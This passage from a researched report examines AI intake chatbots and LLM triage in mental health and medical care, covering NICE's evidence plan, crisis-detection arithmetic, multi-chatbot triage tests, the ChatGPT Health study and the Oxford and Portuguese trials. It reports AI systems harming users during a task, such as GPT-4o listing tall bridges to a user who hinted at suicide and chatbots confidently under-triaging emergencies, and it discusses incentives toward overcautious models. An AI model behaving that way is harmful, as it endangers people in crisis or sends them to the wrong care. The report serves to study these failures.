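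A company that wants NICE to consider its software's suggested diagnoses should compare diagnoses made by clinicians working alone with those made by clinicians who see the suggestions, and check both sets against a standard diagnostic interview. Such a study could show how often a wrong suggestion misleads a clinician, which Limbic's 40 example cases could not.

Data collection under the plan starts at referral, and its listed outcomes do not specifically include what happens to people whom the chatbot sends elsewhere. The companies could therefore complete the research without answering the question that most worried the committee's experts.

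When NICE published the plan, the four company-sponsored studies that its assessors had listed were still under way or had not yet reported:

| Study | Comparison | Participants | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic, randomized trial | Newer and older versions of Limbic Access | 5,030 | December 2024 |
| Limbic, Surrey study | Newer and older versions of Limbic Access | 3,715 with data so far | Not given |
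| Limbic, observational study | Limbic Access and other self-referral methods | 300,000 | December 2025 |
| Wysa, randomized trial | Wysa's tools and other referral methods | 100 | July 2025 |

Limbic's randomized trial can show whether the newer software improves on the older version, but not whether either is better than a web form or a phone call. Limbic's observational study makes that comparison with far more people, but without random assignment. Only Wysa's trial randomly assigns people to a chatbot or an ordinary referral route. With 100 participants, it might detect a large time saving, but it could easily miss a serious error that is uncommon.

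The companies had until January 2026 to confirm that they had agreements to collect the evidence, and their first annual update was due that July. In July 2026, NICE's resources page for the guidance, renumbered from HTE30 to HTG756, still listed only documents from July 2025. Services can keep using both chatbots during the three-year period, which runs until July 2028.

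## Missed crises: tests of chatbots on psychiatric and medical emergencies

A missed crisis is the uncommon error that matters most. Talking Therapies is not an emergency service, but some people will open its website during an emergency. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. Their reasons included having no access to a professional and not wanting to burden other people. Some people in similar situations will probably use a self-referral chatbot.

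### How a chatbot notices a crisis

The simplest way to detect a crisis is to ask a direct question. The last PHQ-9 question asks how often in the past two weeks the person has thought of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any program can apply a rule to the answer, and its makers can easily check that rule. But the question covers both passing thoughts of death and thoughts of self-harm, so a tool needs to ask about plans and intent before raising an alarm. The question can also miss people who are in danger for another reason, such as having stopped eating, because they can honestly answer "not at all".

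A tool can also run a classifier, software that sorts text into categories, on what the person types. This may detect risk in someone who ticks "not at all" when asked about suicidal thoughts but then writes "I can't see myself being here at Christmas". It may also wrongly flag a figure of speech such as "this job is killing me".

An LLM can consider the whole message, which should help it catch indirect hints, but it can still misjudge them badly. Ajmani and colleagues cite a test in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, listed bridges.

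### What should happen next

Once a tool has noticed a crisis, it should show the person crisis contacts and alert the service, and a clinician should call.

According to Ajmani and colleagues, helplines reduce the immediate risk for callers, but few people call a number shown without context. General chatbots don't always show a number at all. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help. ChatGPT lets users name a trusted person for it to contact, but *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) warns that a person in crisis may struggle to set this up.

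Staff have to read an alert before they can act on it, and about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). Suppose Dana reported suicidal intent at eleven on a Friday night and the service's staff came back at nine on Monday. The chatbot would have told her to contact emergency services, but for 58 hours nobody at the service would know whether she had. When a clinician did call, she might not answer, or might say she was fine.

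These losses multiply. If, hypothetically, the software detects 90% of crises, staff read 90% of the alerts in time and they reach 80% of the people they call, about 35% of people in crisis would not be reached in time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8), even though the software missed only 10%.

### Why most alerts are false

False alarms are the other half of the problem, as the earlier example of 1,000 users showed. For a whole service, take 10,000 referrals, a little less than an average Talking Therapies service gets in a year, and suppose that 2% of the people are in crisis. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 180 of the 200 and misses 20. It also flags 10% of the other 9,800, which makes 980 false alarms. The share of alerts that are true depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the share of people who are in crisis):

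True share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 15.5%

Staff would get 1,160 alerts a year, or about 22 a week. Calling each person for 20 minutes would take nearly 390 hours a year, and most of those people would not be in crisis. The absence of an alert is more informative, since only 20 of the 8,840 people without one, or about 1 in 440, are in crisis.

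If a lower threshold raised the detector's sensitivity to 95% but cut its specificity to 80%, the service would find 10 more people but also raise 980 more false alarms. Raising specificity instead would greatly reduce the workload. At 99% specificity, with sensitivity still at 90%, there would be only 98 false alarms, and about 65% of alerts would be true.

The 2% is an assumption, and it may be too high if "crisis" means immediate danger to life. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Jessica Smithson*, a coroner's report, describes a crisis text service that each day receives 1,500 to 2,000 texts and contacts the police about 28 cases of immediate risk to life. That is 1.4% to 1.9% of texts, even though people contact the service because they are in crisis.

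In October 2025, OpenAI estimated a far lower figure for ChatGPT, with 0.15% of active users showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, only 1.3% of alerts from the same detector, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would be correct.

Predicting suicide is even harder, because deaths are much rarer than crises. The Human Givens Institute's *Focus on Assessment of Suicide Risk* (2022) quotes guidance that fewer than 5% of people flagged by risk scales go on to have the predicted outcome.

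### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

The broadest test of how well general chatbots sort psychiatric cases by urgency is *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026). Each chatbot read one message about a case and chose one of four levels:

- A: self-care or routine follow-up
- B: an assessment within a week
- C: an assessment within 24 to 48 hours
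- D: immediate emergency assessment

Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression in a parent whose children may be in danger. An LLM wrote a case for each combination at each of the four levels, for a total of 112 cases. One of the psychiatrists checked them all and rejected none. A second LLM turned each case into a message from the patient, or from a relative or friend. The messages were typically about 560 words long and contained every fact needed for the right answer.

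The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), choosing level C in all 23. The last column below combines the paper's results for levels A to C.

| Chatbot | Emergencies under-triaged | Less urgent cases over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 28 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 of 28 | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 28 | 73% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0 of 28 | 75% |
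| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 28 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 28 | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 28 | 77% |
| Grok-4 | 1 of 26 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 28 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 28 | 52% |
| Grok-3 | 2 of 25 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 28 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 28 | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 of 28 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8 of 28 | 58% |

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 accounted for 14 of the 23 misses. The other 13 chatbots together missed 2.5% of the emergencies they were given. But each chatbot was tested on only 28 emergencies, so even one that missed none could have a true miss rate of up to 12%.

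Over-triage was far more common, occurring in 61% of the less urgent cases, though nearly all of these errors were by a single level. The chatbots sent almost half of the level C cases to emergency care, but at most 5% of cases at levels A and B. Most people who contact a therapy service probably belong at those lower levels. A chatbot like these would tell many of them to see someone sooner than necessary, but would send few to hospital by mistake.

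The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between triage levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues devised a simple correction to relabel each chatbot's answers, then tested it on newly worded messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies. The corrections still need to be tested on new cases.

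For intake tools, the most useful finding is that the chatbots missed only emergencies in which suicide was not the main risk. They were correct in all 89 trials of the six cases, out of 28 emergencies, where it was. The 23 misses came from nine other cases. Seven chatbots under-triaged a person with severe panic who had eaten too little for five days and was not safe alone. Five under-triaged a person with dementia and delirium who was refusing food, fluids and critical medication. The chatbots often described the danger correctly, then chose level C because the person was not suicidal or violent. A self-referral chatbot that raises an alarm only when someone reports suicidal intent would miss the same people. The chatbots rated their confidence "high" for all 23 misses, so checking only low-confidence answers would not have caught them.

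The reference ratings also have limits. Fifty clinicians rated the cases independently, with five to eight clinicians rating each case. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 58% for a clinician and a chatbot. At least three-quarters of the raters chose the same level for only 62 of the 112 cases. For cases that at least three-quarters rated as emergencies, the chatbots' miss rate was 8.1%. The clinicians spent under two minutes on each case. Specialties are known for only 12 of the 50, and one of those 12 was a psychiatrist.

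The results don't seem to depend on having the chatbots choose from four levels. When the researchers asked for one sentence of advice instead, the chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies and still over-triaged far more often than they under-triaged. Two authors work for Microsoft, which makes its own health chatbots and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health version of ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

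The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added test results. It presented each of these 60 cases in 16 ways, for a total of 960 interactions. The presentations varied details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle like having no insurance. Three doctors had used published guidelines to set the right level for each case. The four levels resembled those in the psychiatric test, and half of the cases had two acceptable answers.

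The 52% is 33 of 64 responses. All 64 concern just two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
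| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six conditions the rate is 17%. Neither percentage is a good guide to emergencies in general, because each depends on which conditions the team happened to choose. The 64 responses are also weaker evidence than they seem. One peer reviewer pointed out that changing the patient's race or gender hardly affected the answers, so the team had not really tested the system 960 times. The study provides solid evidence for a narrower but still worrying finding. ChatGPT Health usually told a person with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often giving as a reason that the person could still speak in full sentences.

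It also told people to see a doctor in 65% of responses to cases that needed only care at home. None of those responses sent anyone to the emergency department, according to Healthcare Brew (2026), a trade newsletter.

In the cases with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted in 13% of responses when the prompt included a remark such as someone playing down the symptoms, and in 3% when it didn't. This could matter for mental health, since people who are ashamed of their symptoms may well play them down themselves.

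### The suicide banner

The 52% includes no psychiatric cases. The team tested suicide risk separately, by checking whether ChatGPT Health displayed its banner for the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the American helpline. Seven scenarios involved suicidal thoughts, and with two versions of each and 16 variations they produced 224 responses. The banner appeared in 41 of them, or 18%. (Healthcare Brew reports 4 of 14 cases, which counts every case where it appeared at least once.)

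In one scenario, a suicidal person had identified a method. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, but never when it also included laboratory results and vital signs, even though such results do not make the person safer.

In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior author calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but "erratic" fits the counts better. An alert appeared in 17% of responses when the person had identified a method and in 20% when they had not, and two of the seven scenarios produced 39 of the 41 alerts. In their reply to the peer reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves describe the alert's behaviour as "unpredictably inconsistent".

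The banner and the written advice can also be inconsistent. In the psychiatric cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in only 1 of 64 responses. A suicidal person could therefore receive sensible advice to see a doctor within two days but no number to call that night.

### OpenAI's reply and the retests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company's main objection is that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. The test required the chatbot to answer with a single letter, A to D, even if it would normally ask for more information.

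Peer reviewers had raised the same point. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real patients give messier and less complete information, so the true error rate is probably higher. That is plausible, but a chatbot that can ask about missing facts might do better.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic version of the 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The last column covers the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

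| Message | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

So the same models, given the same medical facts, can appear to miss a sixth or a half of emergencies. Much of the difference comes from the scale, which has no option between "go now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". For symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically told the person to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the free-text answers and often scored this advice as level C. Every free-text miss involved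 same-day advice of this kind.

The symptoms-only asthma case was a problem in every format. A doctor who audited the answers disagreed that the asthma cases needed the emergency department, and those cases accounted for 28 of the 33 misses behind the original 52%. This opinion goes against three doctors and published guidelines, but it makes the 52% less certain.

Conversation has not been shown to fix the problem either. In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that more natural interaction restored the models' performance. They withdrew that as a general claim when patient-style messages with free-text answers did slightly worse on the full set of cases. Their tests also stopped after one reply, although 37% of the free-text answers included a question for the patient.

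They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia, and no independent retest seems to have appeared. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes a later version called Health in ChatGPT. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai test, according to Weilnhammer and colleagues.

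The best evidence on longer conversations comes from an evaluation published in August 2026 by Transluce, a research organisation. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better than older ones to obvious crises and more often helped users reach human support. They were weaker when the danger was less clear, for example when a user asked for help with a story that seemed to be about their own suicide. Transluce also found that, apart from showing banners with crisis contacts, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models accessed through the developer interface. Most of the tests described here used that interface, so their results may hold reasonably well for the apps too.

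### From written cases to intake tools

The percentages from these tests do not apply to Limbic Access or Wysa's tool, which give everyone fixed questions and leave the choice of care to a clinician. The test messages also contained every relevant fact, while the comments people left on Limbic Access averaged eight or nine words. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, warns that LLMs do well with tidy case descriptions but may be unsafe with incomplete ones, and members of the public leave a lot out. The intake tools have an advantage here because direct questions can reveal facts that people would not volunteer.

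Self-referral chatbots have another advantage in that a clinician assesses users afterwards, but the assessment can come late. Chatbot users in the Everyturn study waited about 15 days for one. A doctor watching the conversation live could step in within minutes, whereas the 20 people missed in the example of 10,000 referrals would wait in the ordinary queue.

It is unclear how many crises the deployed tools catch. The scope of NICE's assessment listed outcomes such as the accuracy of the information collected, completion rates and time saved, but not missed crises or the time staff take to respond to an alert.

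Services could calculate their chatbot's crisis detection rate from their own records. Each time a clinician finds someone in crisis at assessment, the service could check whether the chatbot had flagged that person. It would also have to follow up people who never reached an assessment, for example through emergency department records, because they may include the most serious missed crises. With 200 crises, a service could measure a true detection rate of 90% to within about four percentage points.

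### Coroners' reports

Investigations of individual deaths can reveal failures that are not visible in averages. In England and Wales, a coroner who believes that action could prevent further deaths can send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to the organisations concerned. According to the Office for National Statistics, the coroner's role is to identify concerns, not to prescribe solutions.

Coroners have sent reports to Talking Therapies services. One of them, *William Grieve* (Serrano, 2025), went to Stoke Talking Therapies, a crisis team and the local NHS trust after a suicide. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that reviewed coroners' reports, describes a talking therapies team and a community mental health team in the same trust that could not see each other's notes.

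Self-referral could make that kind of gap more dangerous. A GP's letter may mention that a patient was under the care of a crisis team last month, but someone who refers themselves may leave this out. If the therapy service can't see the crisis team's notes, neither the chatbot nor the clinician who reads its report will know.

It is also unclear whether any coroner has linked a death to a self-referral chatbot. Even a complete search of coroners' reports could undercount such deaths, because a person who gives up halfway through the questions may leave no referral for a coroner to find.

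## Misdirected care: the Oxford trial with 1,298 members of the public

Most of the crisis tests gave a chatbot a complete written case and assessed only its answer. In ordinary use, a person decides which symptoms to mention, reads the reply and then chooses where to go. That choice can be wrong even if the chatbot has all the medical knowledge it needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost during these steps.

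### Ten scenarios and four groups

The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 British adults online between August and October 2024. Each participant read a scenario, imagined having the symptoms at home, and said which health service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Most did this for two scenarios.

The ten scenarios, none of them psychiatric, ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants could choose self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department (A&E) or an ambulance. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right choice. Four other doctors, who did not know that choice, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

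The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. The controls mostly used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website, so the trial compared chatbots with ordinary web searches rather than with no help. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios directly, without a participant.

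| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant names one | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | About 47% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant chooses the right service | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | About 43% |

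(The figures for the controls are estimates from the paper's other statistics.)

Chatbot users chose the right service about as often as the controls did. With 600 answers in each group, the trial could have missed a real benefit of around five percentage points, but probably not a much larger one. Chatbot users were clearly worse at naming a relevant condition, and the controls' odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

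Bean and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that chatbot users were "no better than the control group" on either outcome, which understates the second finding. On their website, they say people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment", which overstates the results because the trial found no difference for choosing a service.

People in all four groups tended to choose too low a level of care. Participants who had used GPT-4o were still more likely than the controls to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

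### Where the accuracy went

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, and participants' final answers included one at most 34.5% of the time. So the larger drop came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition.

One reason is that the right suggestion usually came with wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

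The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A model answering alone could list several, which gave it more chances to match.

On their own, the models recognised conditions 95% of the time but chose the right service only 56% of the time. If every participant had described everything and followed the advice, their accuracy in choosing a service would have risen only from about 43% to about 56%.

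### One headache, described twice

In the haemorrhage scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, includes what two participants typed to GPT-4o.

The first participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids and painkillers. The participant had left out that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign of a bleed. GPT-4o didn't check how it had started, although this might well have changed the advice. The omission only partly excuses the reply, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

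The second participant reported the same symptoms, but called the pain "the worst headache ever", said it was sudden and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room or call emergency services. We can't tell which of these changes led to the different advice. Chance may also have contributed, because LLMs can answer the same message differently each time.

Someone who followed the first reply would have stayed at home with a potentially fatal bleed. In other conversations, the advice was sound but the participant did not follow it. Both problems lead people to the wrong place for care, but better questions would help only when the advice is wrong.

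Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The Star reports that the model suggested indigestion.

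The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing details. One reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. In another conversation, the model gave a participant in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

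### Questions an intake tool can ask

An intake tool can ask everyone with a headache whether it started suddenly and require an answer before moving on, so it doesn't rely on people to volunteer the right details. If Dana told a general chatbot only that she was sleeping badly, it might give her advice about bedtimes, whereas Limbic Access would still take her through the PHQ-9 and GAD-7.

Fixed questions can still miss problems, as the GAD-7 missed Dana's social anxiety. Each extra question also gives people another chance to give up.

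Designers can also build an LLM to ask for missing details. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies, with a total of 163 people, on how participants used LLMs for their own health questions. The team built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for context before answering, and in a randomized, blinded comparison participants rated it more helpful and relevant than a standard version. Participants were rating the conversation, and people can be very pleased with advice that sends them to the wrong place for care.

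Intake tools can also reduce the errors people make after they get advice, because a tool can name one destination and send the referral itself instead of offering two or three possible conditions. But nobody then catches the tool's mistakes, as one participant in the Oxford trial did after noticing that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms in the kidney stone scenario and steering it to the right conclusion.

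### Newer models and the missing repeat

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now several generations old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that ChatGPT's newer models are significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That should help with failures like the first headache conversation.

Greater medical knowledge would probably help more with choosing a service than with naming conditions, which the old models already did well when they had all the facts. But newer models still depend on what people tell them. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' follow-up to the ChatGPT Health study, the 2026 models made more over-triage than under-triage errors when the case included test results (76 against 34). With symptoms only, under-triage was slightly more common (103 against 94).

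Simulated patients don't seem to be a good substitute for people, though they are a cheap way to test new models. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participant. The simulated participants chose the right service 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, well above the human results. They also often had difficulty with different scenarios than people did. Transluce's crisis tests also used simulated users, so their results call for some caution.

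Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its human users scored below 20%.

The closest repeat of the Oxford trial is a Chinese trial with a listed enrolment of 6,360 people. Its record is republished on the website Syfrah (2025). Participants read one of 48 cases, made a first choice, then consulted either the LLM DeepSeek or a search engine and chose again. The trial ended in July 2025, so it tested models from that year or earlier, and the record gives no results. A repeat with 2026 models and real users should record whether the model asked for the missing details and where people decided to go. If newer models ask but people still choose badly, the remaining problem is how the models present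 their advice.

### Ada in a Portuguese hospital network

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a study of Ada, a symptom checker that asks about a person's symptoms, lists likely conditions and recommends how urgently to seek care. CUF, Portugal's largest private health network, had built Ada into its app. Six of the eleven authors work for Ada Health and four for CUF, though a CUF statistician audited the analysis independently of Ada.

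Between November 2023 and October 2024, 1,470 adults with symptoms of their own joined the study. They told the app where they planned to seek care, completed Ada's assessment, read its report and stated their plan again. The app showed them links to services, such as a same-day GP appointment or a video consultation, only after they had restated their plan. The researchers checked CUF's records for the next 14 days and emailed people who did not appear there. Three CUF doctors later judged which level of care each patient had needed.

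Before the assessment, 29.8% of the 382 people in the main comparison had an appropriate plan. In the end, 64.4% went to an appropriate service. Ada Health's *Care utilization* page calls this a "216% increase", but the later figure is 2.16 times the earlier one, a 116% increase.

Most of that improvement came after people had read Ada's report. Among the 363 people with ratings of both plans, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0% to 35.3% immediately after the report, while the share with an inappropriate plan stayed at about 59%. Ada seems mainly to have helped people who had been unsure.

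Yet the doctors judged that Ada had recommended the most appropriate urgency in 77% of cases. This looks a lot like the Oxford result, in that the advice was good but the people who read it made much poorer decisions. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Ada's advice had no category for specialists, whom more than half of the participants planned to see.

The booking links may have closed much of the gap. Visits to primary care were far more common than people had planned (42% against 16%), and visits to specialists were less common (30% against 50%). Cotte and colleagues did not record which links people clicked, so they attribute the change to the whole package rather than to Ada alone.

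Without a control group, though, nobody knows how many people would have changed their plans anyway. Someone who intends to see a specialist may find the first appointment is three weeks away and go to a GP. Symptoms also get better or worse over a fortnight.

The ratings may favour what people did over what they had planned. The doctors worked from the notes of visits that had taken place, and a doctor who reads that a GP dealt with the problem may conclude that a GP was the right choice. The doctors did not know what the patient had planned or what Ada had advised, but that does not remove this bias.

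The main comparison also covered a small and unusual group. CUF invited 33,746 app users, and the doctors rated 385 visits outside the emergency department, about 1% as many. To join, people had to share their report with CUF, which mainly makes sense if they already intend to go there. The panel could not judge the 50 people who stayed at home.

### Why the results differ

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) help connect the two studies in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. They randomly assigned 600 German adults to see advice from either Ada or ChatGPT on a real patient's description of symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care before and after seeing the advice.

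| | Bean and colleagues | Kopka and colleagues | Cotte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Three general LLMs | Ada or ChatGPT | Ada with booking links |
| Symptoms | Invented | Another patient's | Participant's own |
| Who entered them | Participant | Researchers | Participant |
| Comparison | Random, with ordinary sources | Before and after, random choice of tool | Before and after, no control group |
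| Right choice | At most 44.2% with an LLM, about 43% without | Ada: 53.2% to 64.5%; ChatGPT: 54.8% to 54.2% | 29.8% to 64.4% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable across columns, because guessing would be right 20% of the time with Bean's five options and 33% with Kopka's three.

In the German trial, the researchers entered the symptoms, so participants couldn't leave out a detail. ChatGPT's advice still did not improve people's choices, while Ada's did. Ada's advantage therefore can't come from asking participants better questions. Its advice may have been more accurate, or people may have found its results easier to use. Cotte and colleagues report that Ada roughly tripled correct recognition of cases suitable for self-care, from 13.1% to 36.9%.

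The German trial may overstate Ada's performance somewhat. Kopka and colleagues chose Ada partly because it had done well in an earlier study that used the same 27 cases, and a tool selected in this way will often do less well on new cases.

Building a tool specifically for triage doesn't make it accurate either. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom checkers chose the right level of care between 11.5% and 90.0% of the time. LLMs ranged from 57.8% to 76.0% and laypeople from 47.3% to 62.4%, so following the worst symptom checkers would make most people's decisions worse.

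The Oxford and Portuguese studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, accurate advice on its own did little to improve people's decisions. CUF's patients, unlike the Oxford participants, could also book a suitable appointment within the app. But only the Oxford trial can show what the tool itself changed, because it included a comparable group who did not use the tool. A fair test of the Portuguese approach would randomly assign patients to the report with booking links, the links alone or the ordinary app.

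### The cost of a wrong destination

The Oxford trial's main score weights all wrong choices equally, so calling an ambulance for a cold counts the same as staying at home with a haemorrhage.

Under-triage mainly harms the patient, who may get treatment too late. It often burdens the service too, since the same patient can arrive later and sicker. Two of the CUF patients who had planned to go to the emergency department, and should have, went elsewhere. One had pneumonia and the other a suspected broken wrist. Ada had correctly recommended emergency care to both.

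Over-triage causes patients a long wait, unnecessary worry and, in a private network, expense. It also takes up staff time that sicker people need. CUF's doctors rated 132 emergency visits and judged 37 (28%) inappropriate.

Avoiding unnecessary visits is one of the main selling points of symptom checkers, and Ada Health advertises that 93% of patients "appropriately avoided an unnecessary ED visit". That figure represents 27 of the 29 people who had planned an emergency visit, gone elsewhere and had a follow-up that the doctors could rate. In the study as a whole, more people made emergency visits than had planned to (21.2% against 13.4%), although the paper's discussion says these visits fell. The increase isn't necessarily bad, because 54 of the 95 emergency visits that the doctors considered appropriate were by people who had not originally intended to go.

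The safety data are only partly reassuring. Of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned, 5 (2.4%) later needed the emergency department. But only 37 people in the study planned an emergency visit but went elsewhere, so most of the 207 made a less risky change, such as seeing a GP instead of a specialist. CUF's records also miss many hospital admissions, because patients often go to public hospitals to avoid a large deposit.

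A person can also judge the urgency correctly but choose the wrong service. If a chatbot sent Dana to a sleep clinic, she might wait weeks for an appointment, hear that she needed psychological treatment and have to start again. The clinic would have used an appointment that another patient needed. Rollwage and colleagues counted changes of therapy after referral, which capture some of these errors, but only among people who reach the service.

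How much over-triage a tool should accept depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a headache is a haemorrhage, *M* is the harm of missing one and *V* is the cost of an unnecessary emergency visit. Sending the person to hospital is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *V*, or *p* > *V* ÷ (*V* + *M*)

If missing a haemorrhage is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary visit (an invented ratio), the tool should advise a visit for anyone whose chance of haemorrhage is above 1%. That advice would be right even though about 99 in 100 visits by people just above the threshold would turn out to be unnecessary.

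Patients, hospitals and companies may well disagree about the ratio. A company that makes a general chatbot doesn't pay for unnecessary hospital visits, but a missed emergency could damage its reputation or lead to a lawsuit. Bean and colleagues warn that these companies may have an incentive to make their models overcautious, though they found no significant sign of this in their trial. A therapy service can set a lower threshold for a crisis alert than a hospital can for sending an ambulance, because the service can resolve a false alarm with perhaps a 20-minute phone call.

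## Randomized trials of intake chatbots in Chinese clinics

Like the Oxford team, researchers in China have used random assignment, but with real patients in working hospitals. They randomized which patients would talk to a chatbot before seeing a doctor.

### Specialists without referral letters

Patients in China commonly refer themselves to specialists, booking directly without a family doctor to interpret their condition first (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Directional AI Advice*). Family doctors are also scarce, with 2.77 per 10,000 people compared with 12.8 in Western Europe (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*).

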